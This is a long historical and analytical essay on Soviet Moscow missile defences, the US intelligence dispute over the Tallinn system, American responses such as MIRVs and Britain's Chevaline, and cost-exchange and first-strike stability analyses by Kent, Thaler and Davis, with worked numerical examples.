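Neither Moscow system ever faced a realistic attack, even in tests. System A's 1961 interception and the tests that followed showed that an interceptor could reach a warhead. The American Nike-Zeus tests showed the same, with 10 successes in 14 attempts against intercontinental missiles in 1962 and 1963, according to *Status of the Development of the Antiballistic Missile Systems*. By then, however, attackers were expected to send a cloud of objects instead of a single warhead.

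After the Soviet Union and the United States agreed in 1963 to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere and in space, engineers could no longer explode a nuclear interceptor beside a warhead to measure its effects on the target and the radars. They had measurements from the high-altitude explosions of 1961 and 1962, but none from dozens of explosions within a few minutes, so they had to calculate those effects.

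Successful tests of single interceptors don't show how a whole system will perform, because all the interceptors rely on the same few radars and computers. Tests against one or two targets won't reveal a software fault that appears only when 50 objects arrive together, and such a fault can make every interceptor fail at once. The American agencies had the same difficulty in assessing the Soviet systems, and acknowledged in a 1982 CIA estimate that they had not analysed how those systems would perform against many warheads at once.

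During the American debate over missile defence, President Kennedy's former science adviser Jerome Wiesner complained to Time that experts lacked vital data on both the attacking missiles and the defence (*The ABM*). "So we just pick some numbers that seem rational," he said, adding that people then used the numbers to make whatever point suited them.

Soviet engineers could build their own decoys and practise against them at Sary Shagan, but they could not be sure what the American missiles would carry.

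## How did the United States and its allies respond?

In the mid-1960s American intelligence agencies were watching two Soviet construction programmes. One was the A-35, which was being built on old anti-aircraft sites. The agencies named the other, much larger programme after Tallinn, the Estonian capital, where construction had first worried them.

Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, described both the Moscow and Tallinn systems in a draft memorandum for President Lyndon Johnson, the Department of Defense's *Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X* (1966). He counted six complexes under construction around Moscow and expected 96 launchers there by 1970–71, though the Soviet Union finished only 64. US intelligence agencies had identified at least 22 Tallinn complexes across the north-west of European Russia and around Leningrad and Moscow. Most had three launch sites with six launchers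 each, making roughly 400 launchers in all. If they were meant for missile defence, the Soviet Union was well on the way to a nationwide defence.

### The Tallinn dispute

The sites' layout, equipment and radars all suggested a defence against aircraft. But such a defence would work best against fast bombers at high altitude and would be useless against the American B-52s, which were to fly in low. Some analysts doubted that the Soviet Union would spend so much on a defence that could not stop them. They also noted that a missile defence of this type would be far cheaper than the A-35.

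Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, set out the disagreement for Johnson in *Memorandum From Director of Central Intelligence Helms to President Johnson*. He thought Tallinn was an improved defence against high-flying aircraft and the missiles they launched, though he could not rule out a ballistic missile defence role. Intelligence officers at the State Department, the Navy, the Atomic Energy Commission and the National Security Agency shared his view, but the Defense Intelligence Agency did not.

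The argument was largely about radar. The radars at the Tallinn sites were too weak to find a distant warhead. According to the intelligence estimate that McNamara quoted, the sites could defend large areas if the Hen House or Dog House radars gave them a target's location, but many were in places where those radars could not help. Without that help, each site could protect little more than itself. The analysts also knew very little about the interceptor, so anyone who believed that Tallinn was a missile defence had to assume that its missile was suitable.

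Sayre Stevens, in *'Foretesting' ABM Systems*, criticised the same kind of reasoning in a related case. Another analyst had designed a hypothetical missile defence around the Hen House radar, shown mathematically that it would work, and concluded that the Soviet Union was building something like it. Stevens objected that technical intelligence could establish only what was possible. A CIA history notes that by the mid-1960s the agencies had more information but also more opportunities to interpret it differently.

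Soviet officers made the worst interpretation easier to believe. In May 1966 a Colonel Grechko of the Moscow air defence district wrote that missile defences protected the capital "and the entire country". When the American army attaché asked a Soviet general in January 1967 whether there were any missile defences outside Moscow and Leningrad, the general became uncomfortable and changed the subject. The CIA's *Soviet Statements on Strategic Defensive Missile Systems* (1967) records both episodes and warns that the few times Soviet officers had misled American attachés, they had always exaggerated.

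By late 1967 new information had strengthened Helms's view. The Tallinn missile turned out to be an air defence weapon, which Western analysts called the SA-5. But the fear that the Soviet Union might upgrade such missiles to stop warheads lasted into the 1970s.

### Insuring against the worst case

New American missiles took years to develop, so McNamara planned for the defences the Soviet Union might have by the time they were ready, rather than waiting for the dispute to end. His memorandum projected 1,000 long-range and 2,000 short-range Soviet interceptors by mid-1971. Its "greater-than-expected" case assumed 4,200 long-range interceptors that year and 7,200 by 1974. The Soviet Union finished 64 launchers for the A-35 and fielded no short-range interceptors until the A-135.

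The memorandum described the main projection as "extensive but not infeasible". McNamara had a good reason to take it seriously, because the Soviet Union had spent much more than the United States on air defence for more than a decade, even though American commanders believed that about 85 per cent of their bombers would get through. The Soviet government might also spend heavily on ineffective missile defences.

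Glenn Kent, an Air Force general and analyst, describes how the insurance began in his 2008 RAND memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*. Kent worked for Harold Brown, the Pentagon's director of research and engineering. Brown drafted a letter for McNamara to sign, instructing Brown to find ways of countering a nationwide Soviet defence. McNamara added that he was not convinced the Soviet Union could build one or meant to, but that waiting might prove very costly.

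Within a month Kent drafted a reply with five proposals. He proposed that the Navy get a larger submarine missile, which became Poseidon, and a new front end for it with multiple warheads. For the Minuteman, he proposed a front end that could send several warheads and decoys to different targets, and a more powerful third stage to carry the extra weight. The fifth proposal was a research programme to look for better penetration aids. McNamara returned the letter within a week with "OK RMC" written beside each item.

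According to McNamara's memorandum, the United States had already spent about $1.2 billion on penetration aids over the previous five or six years, so the work had begun around 1960 or 1961, earlier than Kent's account suggests. When it began, Soviet leaders were still saying in public that nobody could stop a ballistic missile. American engineers could study how to get through a defence without having seen one because they were trying to build their own.

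### What a dollar of defence was worth

American planners needed to know whether they could keep up if the Soviet Union expanded its defences, and whether the United States should build its own. They used the cost-exchange ratio for both questions. It compares what a defender must spend to keep a given share of its people alive with what the attacker must spend to undo that protection.

Kent directed the study that made the ratio influential. Its summary, the Department of Defense's *A Summary Study of Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1964), drew on work by all three services and the civil defence office. The analysts allocated money to fallout shelters first, because spending $5.2 billion on them would save 20 to 30 per cent of the American population in a wide range of attacks. They then divided the rest among missile defence, bomber defence, anti-submarine forces and strikes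 on Soviet missiles so that an extra dollar would save the same number of lives in each category. They assumed that Soviet planners would adjust their attack to whatever the United States built.

They did the same for a Soviet defence against American missiles, and gave the Soviet Union interceptors as good as those of Nike-X, the system the US Army was developing. Beyond a fixed cost of $2.4 billion, such a defence would cost about $2 million for each object it shot down. The study measured missile payload in units of 1,000 pounds (about 450 kilograms), enough for five small warheads. The sum is short:

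- Soviet cost of stopping five more warheads: 5 × $2 million = $10 million
- American cost of delivering five more warheads by submarine: about $7 million

The United States could therefore cancel each extra dollar of Soviet defence with 70 cents of offence.

The real A-35 was much less cost-effective. McNamara's memorandum put its cost at $15 million or more for each interceptor on a launcher. At that price, stopping the same five warheads with one interceptor each would cost $75 million, and the United States could offset each dollar of Soviet spending on defence by spending about nine cents.

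The results for the defence of the United States were less clear, and the surviving figures are inconsistent. The table shows how many dollars of defence it took to offset one dollar of offence.

| Share of population surviving | United States, as published in 1964 | United States, as Kent later recalled | Soviet Union, as published in 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | – | – | 2.0 |
| 70% | 0.8 | About 2 | 3.2 |
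| 80% | – | – | 5.9 |
| 90% | 1.7 | Probably 6 | – |

Kent says that the published American figures used the official rouble-dollar exchange rate, which made Soviet missiles look too expensive, and that McNamara saw corrected figures. But according to the 1964 study, Soviet weapons were priced in dollars as if American manufacturers had built them, so there should have been no exchange rate to correct. Kent was writing more than 40 years later and had lost many of the graphs. His corrected figures look rather like the study's results for the Soviet Union, and he may have confused the two.

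The study's conclusion was also more hopeful than the one usually drawn from it. The study found that the United States could maintain "a significant potential to limit damage" at reasonable cost. It estimated that if the country spent as much on limiting damage as the Soviet Union spent on causing it, 70 to 75 per cent of Americans would survive a Soviet retaliatory strike.

McNamara drew the opposite conclusion. As Kent remembers it, he said this was a race the United States would probably not win and should avoid, and that critics would describe 70 per cent survival as 60 million dead. He preferred to negotiate limits on defences with the Soviet Union. Both conclusions are consistent with the study's published figures, which could show the cost of each level of survival but not which level was worth having.

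### McNamara's case against an American defence

By the end of 1966 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted to deploy Nike-X around 25 cities, partly because the Soviet Union was defending Moscow. McNamara's memorandum argued against it. (The State Department has published another version, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, which opens with similar points.)

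The memorandum estimated American deaths in a war in 1976 that began with a Soviet first strike. Without a missile defence, about 100 million Americans would die. With the 25-city system, the number would fall to 15 million if the Soviet Union did not respond to the system. If it responded by adding 200 mobile missiles, the number would be 90 million. McNamara considered such a response virtually certain because he believed that Soviet leaders needed to be able to retaliate just as much as American leaders did.

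His argument depended on how cheaply the Soviet Union could respond. The memorandum also gives figures for that cost, which depend on how many Americans Soviet leaders thought they had to be able to kill in retaliation to deter an attack.

| American deaths needed to deter | Soviet cost of offsetting each dollar of American defence |
|---|---|
| 22 million | $0.25 |
| 33 million | $0.50 |
| 44 million | $1.00 |
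| 55 million | $1.25 |
| 66 million | $1.67 |

These numbers equal about 10 to 30 per cent of the American population at the time. McNamara's standard for deterring the Soviet Union was the ability to kill roughly 20 to 30 per cent of its people. According to the table, Soviet leaders applying the same standard would have had to spend between $1 and $1.67 for every American dollar. Offence would have cost them less than defence cost the United States only if they had settled for killing a smaller share of Americans.

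McNamara answered that the Soviets could fit MIRVs and penetration aids to their large SS-9 missiles and largely neutralise the American defence in a first strike "at a fraction of the cost". He gave no figure. This option would also be less useful for retaliation, because an American attack might destroy the SS-9s in their silos. The cost-exchange argument was therefore strong against the A-35 but much weaker against a large American defence, at least by McNamara's own numbers.

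On 6 December 1966, Johnson met his advisers in Austin and heard arguments for and against deploying Nike-X, an American missile defence system. *Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas, December 6, 1966* (1966) records the discussion, and the official text is in the State Department's *Draft Notes of Meeting* (1966). General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said nobody could predict how the Soviet Union would respond. He argued that Nike-X would force it to divert money and might save 30 to 50 million lives. McNamara replied that it was "inconceivable" that the Soviet Union would not respond, and that each side would spend $30–40 billion and end up no better off.

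General John McConnell, the head of the Air Force, then argued that the Soviet defences had not been a complete waste because they had made the United States pay heavily to be sure of getting through. McNamara answered that "we have over-reacted". Later in the meeting, McConnell claimed that $2.5 million of American spending on offence could make the Soviet Union spend $80 million on defence. McNamara pointed out that this was his own argument against Nike-X.

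Johnson kept asking for a middle course. McNamara suggested a small defence against Chinese missiles, accidental launches and limited threats, which would also help protect the Minuteman silos. At a summit in Glassboro, Johnson failed to persuade the Soviet premier to limit missile defences. McNamara then announced a thin system in September 1967, meant mainly to defend against China. The United States also went ahead with its insurance against the Soviet defences.

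### Warheads for radars and launchers

The United States also planned to destroy the Soviet defences at the start of a war. A history by the Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, shows that in early 1968 it had more than 100 Minuteman missiles, over a tenth of its intercontinental missiles, aimed at these defences. According to Unredacted, an unspecified number of Polaris missiles were also aimed at them. The targets included Hen House radars, Tallinn sites, and the radars and launchers around Moscow, although none of the Moscow complexes began even trial operation until 1972.

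Kent's memoir shows how planners could arrive at such numbers. In the mid- to late 1960s, the war planners in Omaha assigned five warheads to each of 40 suspected Tallinn sites, 200 in all. Three analysts from McNamara's office called this "ridiculous". General McConnell asked Kent to show that the analysts were wrong.

Kent assumed that each site had 15 interceptors and used one against each attacking warhead. He also assumed that each interceptor had an 80 per cent chance of stopping a warhead, and that a single warhead getting through would destroy the site. He then calculated how many of 1,000 American warheads would reach their other targets.

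| Warheads aimed at each site | Total spent on the sites | Other warheads shot down | Warheads reaching other targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 480 | 520 |
| 1 | 40 | 358 | 602 |
| 2 | 80 | 266 | 654 |
| 3 | 120 | 196 | 684 |
| 4 | 160 | 144 | 696 |
| 5 | 200 | 106 | 694 |

Four or five warheads per site give the best result, so the planners' choice was sound if the assumptions were correct. But the Defense Intelligence Agency had estimated the interceptors' effectiveness at between 20 and 80 per cent, and Kent used the top of the range because he thought a plan should work even in the worst case. At 20 per cent, the best choice is one warhead per site. About 938 warheads would then reach their other targets, compared with fewer than 800 if the planners sent five per site.

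Kent had expected the analysts to challenge the figure of 15 interceptors, but they declined to "get in a numbers game". Their position was stronger than the argument they gave for it, because the sites could not stop missiles and 200 warheads was about a seventh of all those on American missiles in 1966. Destroying anti-aircraft sites would have helped bombers, but Kent's calculation did not count that.

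The greatest success of the Soviet defences was to draw American warheads to their radars and launchers, since the United States could not use those warheads elsewhere. Keeny had advised the White House in 1966 that the Moscow system would have only a small effect on American war plans, but the war planners were apparently unwilling to rely on decoys and chaff.

In 1991 General Lee Butler, who had just taken over the Strategic Air Command, learned in a briefing that the United States planned to hit the outskirts of Moscow with scores of thermonuclear warheads to destroy the city's missile defence. He later wrote that he "could hardly believe" what he was hearing. According to Bruce Blair, a nuclear scholar and former Strategic Air Command officer, 69 of the warheads were aimed at the Don-2N radar alone. The A-135 had 68 short-range interceptors, so if each stopped one warhead, 69 was the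 smallest number that would get one through. This may be a coincidence, but it would explain why the plan assigned such a precise number to one building.

### Did Soviet defences cause the MIRV?

The first American missiles with MIRVs, Minuteman III and Poseidon, entered service in 1970 and 1971. In his memorandum, McNamara called both missiles a hedge against a larger-than-expected Soviet threat, including a full-scale missile defence. At the Austin meeting, his deputy, Cyrus Vance, gave the need to penetrate a missile defence as the reason for going ahead with Poseidon.

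The Soviet defences also influenced the design of the Minuteman III. Kent had to advise Brown on how many warheads each missile should carry. If it carried four or five, each would be too small to be worth having. Kent judged damage to cities by multiplying the number of warheads by the square root of the yield of each, and on that measure two larger warheads were about equal to three smaller ones. Three were better against a missile defence because they gave it more targets and because decoys for smaller warheads would weigh less.

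The 1964 study suggests why planners wanted more warheads instead of simply more decoys. Its calculation of whether the United States could penetrate a Soviet defence used multiple warheads because decoys "might not work". A defender can ignore a decoy it recognises, but has to deal with every real warhead.

Yet the idea was already circulating in September 1964, when the same study listed MIRV among its abbreviations. Kent acknowledges that the services were considering both missiles anyway, but says McNamara's letter prompted action.

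The United States had reasons to want MIRVs besides Soviet missile defences. By Kent's rule of thumb, a missile with four warheads cost twice as much as a missile with one, so each warhead cost half as much. According to a top secret summary in the National Security Archive, the number of missile warheads was expected to rise from 1,400 in 1966 to more than 4,000 by 1972 without any new launchers. The summary lists two benefits, getting through Soviet defences and striking Soviet forces more effectively. The second would have been just as attractive if Moscow had had no defence.

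McNamara's hedge also covered the danger that Soviet missiles with MIRVs might destroy most of the Minutemen in their silos. If fewer missiles survived, each would need to carry more warheads. Kent later based his calculation of how many Minuteman IIIs to deploy on this threat and did not mention missile defence. He arrived at about 550 silos and 1,650 warheads.

There is less direct evidence that the services' own interests drove the decision. The Navy and the Air Force each gained a new missile, and Kent frankly describes in his memoir how hard officers fought for their programmes. This shows that they welcomed the Soviet threat as an argument, but not that they would have won without it.

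The scale of the programme is the hardest part to explain. The memorandum set out plans for 6,931 missile warheads by 1976, far more than were needed to overcome 64 interceptors but a reasonable number against the 7,200 in its worst case. By 1972, analysts had identified the Tallinn missile and a treaty had limited the defence of Moscow, yet the United States continued to deploy MIRVs. Supporters could still argue that MIRVs discouraged the Soviet Union from breaking the treaty. But since the programme continued after the threat it was meant to meet had passed, it must have had other support.

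The documents therefore support a limited version of the claim. Fear of a nationwide Soviet defence explains when McNamara approved MIRVs, why the Minuteman III carried three warheads, and probably much of the programme's original scale. That fear owed more to the Tallinn system, which was not a missile defence, than to the A-35. The United States would probably have built MIRVs anyway, perhaps later and in smaller numbers, because they were a cheap way to attack more targets. The sequence also began before the Soviet effort in strategic defence, which the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* attributed mainly to the size and variety of the American forces that threatened the country.

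### Britain and the Moscow criterion

McNamara told Johnson that most European allies were hostile to an American missile defence deployment, which they expected to speed up the arms race and damage relations with the Soviet Union. Only West Germany had shown even mild interest in a European system, which would have cost at least $6 billion. The British also feared that competition in missile defence "would price them out of the nuclear business".

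Britain had reason to worry, because the A-35 mattered far more to a small nuclear force than to a large one. It had four submarines with 16 Polaris A-3 missiles each, and could count on only one being at sea. Each missile's three warheads counted as one target, so one submarine would have presented 16 targets, and the Soviet Union could have fired four of its 64 interceptors at each.

British planners held that a deterrent they might have to use without the United States must be able to destroy Moscow, a requirement known as the Moscow criterion. Britain therefore had to plan to strike the one Soviet city with a missile defence, when it could have aimed at undefended cities instead.

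Britain's solution was Chevaline, a new front end for Polaris that successive governments developed in secret during the 1970s. It replaced the missile's three warheads with two that could better withstand the radiation from a nuclear interceptor. A small manoeuvring stage carried one of them and released a large number of decoys. Both warheads were aimed at the same target, so Chevaline was not a MIRV. Francis Pym, the defence secretary, revealed its existence to Parliament in January 1980 and put the cost at about £1 billion. Chevaline entered service in 1982.

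Britain may have spent more than it needed to, judging by the Soviet memorandum of 1985. If an unmodified Polaris was as easy to stop as a Pershing II, the A-35M could have stopped only six of a submarine's 16 missiles. But British planners did not have such figures when they began the project, and they had to consider what the Soviet Union might build while Polaris remained in service. The 1972 treaty helped them by limiting the number of interceptors they would have to overcome.

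## Why might a missile defence encourage a first strike?

The main argument that missile defences encourage first strikes is that a defence would be most useful to the country that attacks first. A defence that a full attack would overwhelm may still cope with a much smaller one. A country that strikes first can expect a smaller attack in return, because it will have destroyed many of the enemy's missiles and bombers on the ground.

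### How the argument runs

The argument is that a first strike could destroy many of the other side's weapons, leaving fewer for a missile defence to stop. In the classic example, Wohlstetter estimated that a surprise attack would destroy most of the American bombers at foreign bases. *Nuclear Pre-emption and Crisis Stability, 1985-1990* (Glasser, 1986) describes an exercise a few years later in which the Strategic Air Command put its whole bomber force on alert without notice to see if the aircraft could escape an attack. None took off in time. Missiles in silos and submarines in port are also fixed targets. The attack would probably disrupt the victim's communications as well, so the surviving weapons might arrive a few at a time. This would help a defence like the A-35, which could engage only eight targets at once.

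A defence that can stop 150 warheads makes little difference against 600 if the other 450 are enough to destroy the country, but it might save most of the country against 200. The defence is therefore much more useful to a country that strikes first, because destroying enemy missiles before they are launched leaves fewer warheads to stop.

Nuclear war would still be a disaster for both sides. Traditional deterrence theory compared a first strike with peace, and on that comparison no sane leader would attack. Kent, in *Thinking About America's Defense*, thought that leaders in a crisis might instead compare the damage they would suffer if they went first with the damage they would suffer if they went second, multiplied by the probability that the other side would attack. Glasser similarly argues that assured destruction may matter less once leaders believe that war is imminent. If striking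 first would mean 30 or 50 million fewer deaths, they might do it, even though the retaliation would be unacceptable by peacetime standards.

A country without a missile defence knows that a rival with one would gain by striking first, so it has more reason to fear an attack and to strike before one comes. The rival knows this too. This is Schelling's burglar problem, and the defence increases the value of surprise. Military preparations can make the problem worse. During the 1973 Arab–Israeli war, the United States put its nuclear forces on a low level of alert to show resolve. Glasser points out that an enemy might respond to such a step with a higher alert of its own.

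In the bargaining game in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019), aggression by one side encourages aggression by the other only if conflict does little harm and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, it encourages the other side to back down. Nuclear war is about as destructive as a conflict can be, so this result seems to count against a spiral of fear and aggression. But an effective missile defence makes a spiral more likely, because it reduces the harm war would do to its owner and increases the advantage of striking first.

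The argument still affects American policy. NIPP (2025), an American defence research institute, describes it as part of the reason the United States chose to defend itself only against limited attacks. By this reasoning, a larger defence might provoke a major nuclear rival into building more weapons, or into striking first in a crisis because it expected an American first strike.

### A worked example

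Invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose that two countries have identical nuclear forces. A country that goes first destroys most of the other's weapons and absorbs 200 warheads in retaliation. A country that goes second absorbs 600. Let *D*(*n*) be the share of a country's people and industry that *n* warheads destroy, and suppose that

*D*(*n*) = 1 − exp(−*n*/100)

Under this formula, the first 100 warheads destroy 63 per cent of the country, the next 100 destroy 63 per cent of what is left, and so on. Without a defence, the results are:

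- Going first: *D*(200) = 1 − exp(−2) = 0.865
- Going second: *D*(600) = 1 − exp(−6) = 0.998
- Gap: 0.998 − 0.865 = 0.13

Now suppose that each country has a defence that stops 150 warheads:

- Going first: *D*(50) = 1 − exp(−0.5) = 0.393
- Going second: *D*(450) = 1 − exp(−4.5) = 0.989
- Gap: 0.989 − 0.393 = 0.60

The defence saves almost half of a country that goes first and less than 1 per cent of one that goes second.

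The highest Soviet estimate in the 1985 memorandum was that the A-135 could stop two modern missiles, which probably meant two warheads and their decoys. Stopping two warheads leaves the damage at 0.862 for going first and 0.997 for going second. The gap has grown by only about a quarter of a percentage point, although it now rounds to 0.14. The table gives the results for other defences.

| Warheads stopped | Damage from going first | Damage from going second | Gap | Break-even chance of enemy attack |
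|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.865 | 0.998 | 0.13 | 87% |
| 2 | 0.862 | 0.997 | 0.14 | 86% |
| 50 | 0.777 | 0.996 | 0.22 | 78% |
| 100 | 0.632 | 0.993 | 0.36 | 64% |
| 150 | 0.393 | 0.989 | 0.60 | 40% |
| 200 | 0 | 0.982 | 0.98 | 0% |
| 400 | 0 | 0.865 | 0.86 | 0% |
| 600 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

The last column applies Kent's comparison. If a leader puts the chance of an enemy attack at *p*, the expected damage from waiting is *p* times the damage from going second. Going first reduces expected damage only if *p* exceeds the damage from going first divided by the damage from going second. Without a defence, a leader would have to be more than 87 per cent sure that an attack was coming. A defence that stops 150 warheads lowers this threshold to 40 per cent, which a frightened leader could reach on much weaker evidence. At the A-135's figure of two warheads stopped, the threshold is still 86 per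 cent.

Until the defence can stop 200 warheads, each extra 100 it stops multiplies the gap in damage between going second and going first by about 2.7. Beyond 200, a country that goes first suffers no damage, so further improvements help only a country that goes second, and the gap narrows. A defence that can stop all 600 warheads removes the danger, because a country then suffers no damage whether it goes first or second.

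### Why it matters that damage levels off

The gap widens because damage levels off as an attack grows. Increasing an attack from 50 warheads to 200 adds 47 percentage points of damage, but increasing it from 450 to 600 adds less than one, since there is so little left to destroy. A defence that stops 150 warheads therefore prevents far more damage when the attack is small. If each warhead destroyed a thousandth of the country, the gap would be 0.40 both with and without the defence.

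In practice, damage levels off because an attacker aims at the most valuable targets first, but analysts disagree about how quickly. Kent estimated that 2,000 weapons could destroy 80 per cent of what the United States valued but only about 55 per cent of what the Soviet Union valued, because American people and industry were more concentrated. Chrzanowski (1991), in *Impact of a Reduced Nuclear Weapons Stockpile on Strategic Stability*, suggested that the 1,500 most valuable of about 6,000 Soviet targets held half the total value. Canavan (2001), in *Analysis of Decisions in Multilateral Engagements*, used the same formula as the worked example but with about 1,000 in place of 100. With that value, a defence that stops 150 warheads widens the gap only from 0.27 to 0.31.

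The break-even chance depends less on the shape of the damage curve. Even if damage rises in a straight line, the defence lowers the break-even chance from 33 per cent (200 out of 600) to 11 per cent (50 out of 450), because it stops a larger share of the smaller attack. If damage levelled off more slowly, the argument would therefore be weaker but not refuted.

The example also assumes that the defence protects people and industry, as Moscow's did. A defence of missile silos would have a different effect, because it would leave the victim of a first strike more missiles to retaliate with.

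### Radars that invite an early attack

A missile defence with exposed radars gives both sides a reason to strike first. The Moscow systems depended on a few such radars. An American first strike might have destroyed them in its opening minutes, leaving the interceptors almost useless, but if the Soviet Union had struck first, the radars would have been working when the retaliation arrived.

The United States also had a reason to attack the radars early. In a full attack, it could easily spare the 69 warheads that Blair says it aimed at the Don-2N. After a Soviet first strike, it might have had far fewer weapons and been less able to coordinate them. In a crisis, even a small attack on a radar could look like the start of a full attack, because an attacker would blind the defence first.

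Exposed radars also make the defence weaker, which reduces the temptation to rely on it. Suppose the defence in the example could stop 150 warheads, but 69 would be enough to destroy its radar. An enemy that could still organise its retaliation would attack the radar first and lose 69 warheads instead of 150. The gap between going first and going second would then be 0.26 rather than 0.60, but still twice what it was without a defence.

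Davis (1989), in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, thought that the danger outweighed this reassurance. He wrote that if both sides had effective but vulnerable defences, the instability could be substantially greater than any at the time. Kent and DeValk (1986), in *Strategic Defenses and the Transition to Assured Survival*, likewise thought that vulnerable defences would make it harder to move safely to a world where both sides relied on defences.

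### Kent and Thaler's index

In 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to develop a defence of the whole United States against ballistic missiles. Some supporters said it would improve stability. Kent, by then at RAND, set out to test this claim with two research assistants, Randall DeValk and David Thaler. They developed an index of first-strike stability that combined both sides' incentives in a single number.

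They began by defining the cost of a nuclear war to each side:

cost = share of own side destroyed + 0.3 × share of other side *not* destroyed

The second term reflects the assumption that a government at war wants to damage its enemy but cares more about protecting itself. Kent chose the weight of 0.3, but the method works with other values. If each side loses 70 per cent of what it values, the cost to each is 0.70 for its own losses plus 0.3 × 0.30 for what its enemy keeps, or 0.79. Peace has a cost of zero, so war is always worse than peace in this scheme.

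The index combines four of these costs:

index = (US cost of going first ÷ US cost of going second) × (Soviet cost of going first ÷ Soviet cost of going second)

If going first gives neither side an advantage, both ratios are 1 and so is the index. If either side's cost of going first is zero, the index is 0. Because peace has a cost of zero, each ratio is also a break-even chance like those in the table, except that it takes into account the wish to damage the enemy.

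Applying the index to the worked example gives these results:

- **No defence.** Going first costs 0.865 and going second costs 1.038. The ratio is 0.83 for each side, and the index is 0.69.
- **Each side can stop 2 warheads.** The index is still 0.69 after rounding.
- **Each side can stop 150 warheads.** Going first costs 0.397 and going second costs 1.171. The ratio is 0.34 for each side, and the index is 0.11.
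- **Only one side can stop 150 warheads.** The ratio is 0.38 for the defended side and 0.74 for the other, and the index is 0.28.

In the last case, one side's defence also makes the other side more willing to strike. The undefended side's ratio falls from 0.83 to 0.74, although its own losses do not change. If it waits, it loses most of its weapons and the defence stops three quarters of the rest, so it can be sure of doing serious damage only by striking first.

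Kent used the index mainly to compare one set of forces with another, and did not think a single value showed much about how stable the world was.

### What RAND found

The RAND team first applied its approach to the existing offensive forces, without defences. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) concluded that American and Soviet forces were not unduly unstable, and that reducing the number of weapons would do little for stability and might even make it worse. The type of weapons and how well their owners protected them mattered more.

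Kent concluded from this work that sending submarines to sea and readying bombers for take-off would improve stability, because a first strike would then destroy fewer of them. Many people thought the opposite, that putting nuclear forces on alert made war more likely. Kent's reasoning does not apply to interceptors. When the A-35M's crews brought real missiles to the launchers in a crisis, they reduced the retaliation Moscow could expect without making Soviet offensive forces any safer.

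Other calculations gave less reason for confidence in the forces of the time. Glasser expected crisis instability to increase between 1985 and 1990, but warned that estimates of the outcome of a nuclear war were tremendously uncertain.

Kent and his colleagues then added defences. In one hypothetical case, the United States had 5,000 missile warheads and the Soviet Union had 7,000, and each side's defence could stop 3,800. They assumed that the Soviet Union had many more warheads that could destroy a silo, and that submarines at sea were safe.

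| | United States goes first | Soviet Union goes first |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads fired at the other side's silos | 1,500 | 5,000 |
| Those that get through the defence | 0 | 1,200 |
| Warheads the other side has left to retaliate | 7,000 | 3,800 |
| Those that get through the defence | 3,200 | 0 |

(At the 70 per cent kill rate that Kent assumed for Soviet warheads, the United States would have about 3,500 left to retaliate, not 3,800. The result is the same.)

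If the Soviet Union struck first, no American missile warheads would get through in reply, but 1,200 would get through if it waited and the United States fired all 5,000 of its warheads at Soviet cities. Kent called this "conditional survival", because the Soviet Union would survive only if it struck first. The two sides had equally good defences, but the Soviet Union had a much stronger incentive to attack because it could destroy more of the other side's missiles.

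The team also calculated the index for many combinations of American and Soviet defences, using offensive forces from about 1989. Stability was fairly robust with no defences. It was also robust if both sides had very strong defences, or if only one side did. With only one side defended, that side could handle either a first strike or a retaliation, and the other would suffer terrible damage whether it struck first or second.

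Kent called the region between these extremes a "sinkhole". There, the American defence could stop about 4,000 to 6,000 warheads and the Soviet defence about 2,000 to 5,000, and each side could greatly reduce the damage to itself by striking first. The sinkhole was deepest where the Soviet defence was relatively weak. The Soviet Union had few bombers and kept few of them on alert, so its bombers could not make up for the missile warheads that an American defence would stop.

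In *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, Kent and Thaler (1990) concluded that first-strike stability was robust at the time, but that a nationwide defence on either side, built to compete with the other's offensive forces, would generally erode it. They thought some level of defence might deal with accidental launches, unauthorised attacks and the missiles of smaller nuclear powers without undermining stability, but the first phase of the planned American defence seemed to them to exceed that level. They also concluded that any attempt to move from reliance on offence to reliance on defence would require both sides to keep effective bomber forces.

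The possibility that a limited defence is harmless is especially relevant to Moscow. The ABM Treaty allowed 100 interceptors. Even if each had destroyed a warhead, the Soviet defence would have had only a twentieth of the capacity at which the sinkhole begins.

These findings had little influence on the programme's supporters. Kent once explained the chart to a senior official of the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization, who said "This is where we want to be" while pointing to a spot near the middle, where stability was lowest.

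### Do leaders reason by ratios?

Davis, who also worked at RAND and whose reviewers included Kent, thought such calculations gave too much weight to weapons and too little to people. He wrote short stories in which a leader plausibly decides to strike first, compared them with psychological research on errors of judgement, and arranged the leaders' reasons in a diagram. Most of the paths to a first strike involved desperation and fatalism rather than calculation. The most dangerous beliefs were that total war was inevitable, that the enemy would almost certainly strike first, and that going second would be much worse than going first.

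In Davis's account, an ordinary leader who was not yet desperate would pay little attention to whether striking first improved his country's chances of survival, because he would assume that no country could survive a full nuclear war in any meaningful sense. He would care most about how likely the enemy was to attack.

Davis illustrated the difference with two invented charts. The first, for military officers, showed that going second would destroy noticeably fewer enemy targets than going first. The second, for a prudent leader, showed that casualties at home would be catastrophic in either case. He concluded that going first could make sense only for a leader who was absolutely certain that an attack was coming, and that the standard for certainty should be extremely high.

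This is a serious criticism of the index, but Kent had accepted part of it in advance. He distinguished first-strike stability, which depended only on the two sides' forces, from the broader crisis stability, which also depended on stress, bad information and misjudgement. He did not think anyone could quantify crisis stability. He wanted to make sure that the forces themselves did not push leaders towards war.

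Davis's account of desperate leaders is also consistent with the argument. A leader who had dismissed survival as impossible might, in a desperate crisis, care about it more than anything else and cling to the best-case estimate, which a missile defence could supply. Davis also thought that a moderately effective defence on one side would increase the power of a first strike to coerce the other. But he held that defences could either strengthen or weaken stability, because a leader whose country had a strong and well-protected defence might be less afraid of an enemy attack.

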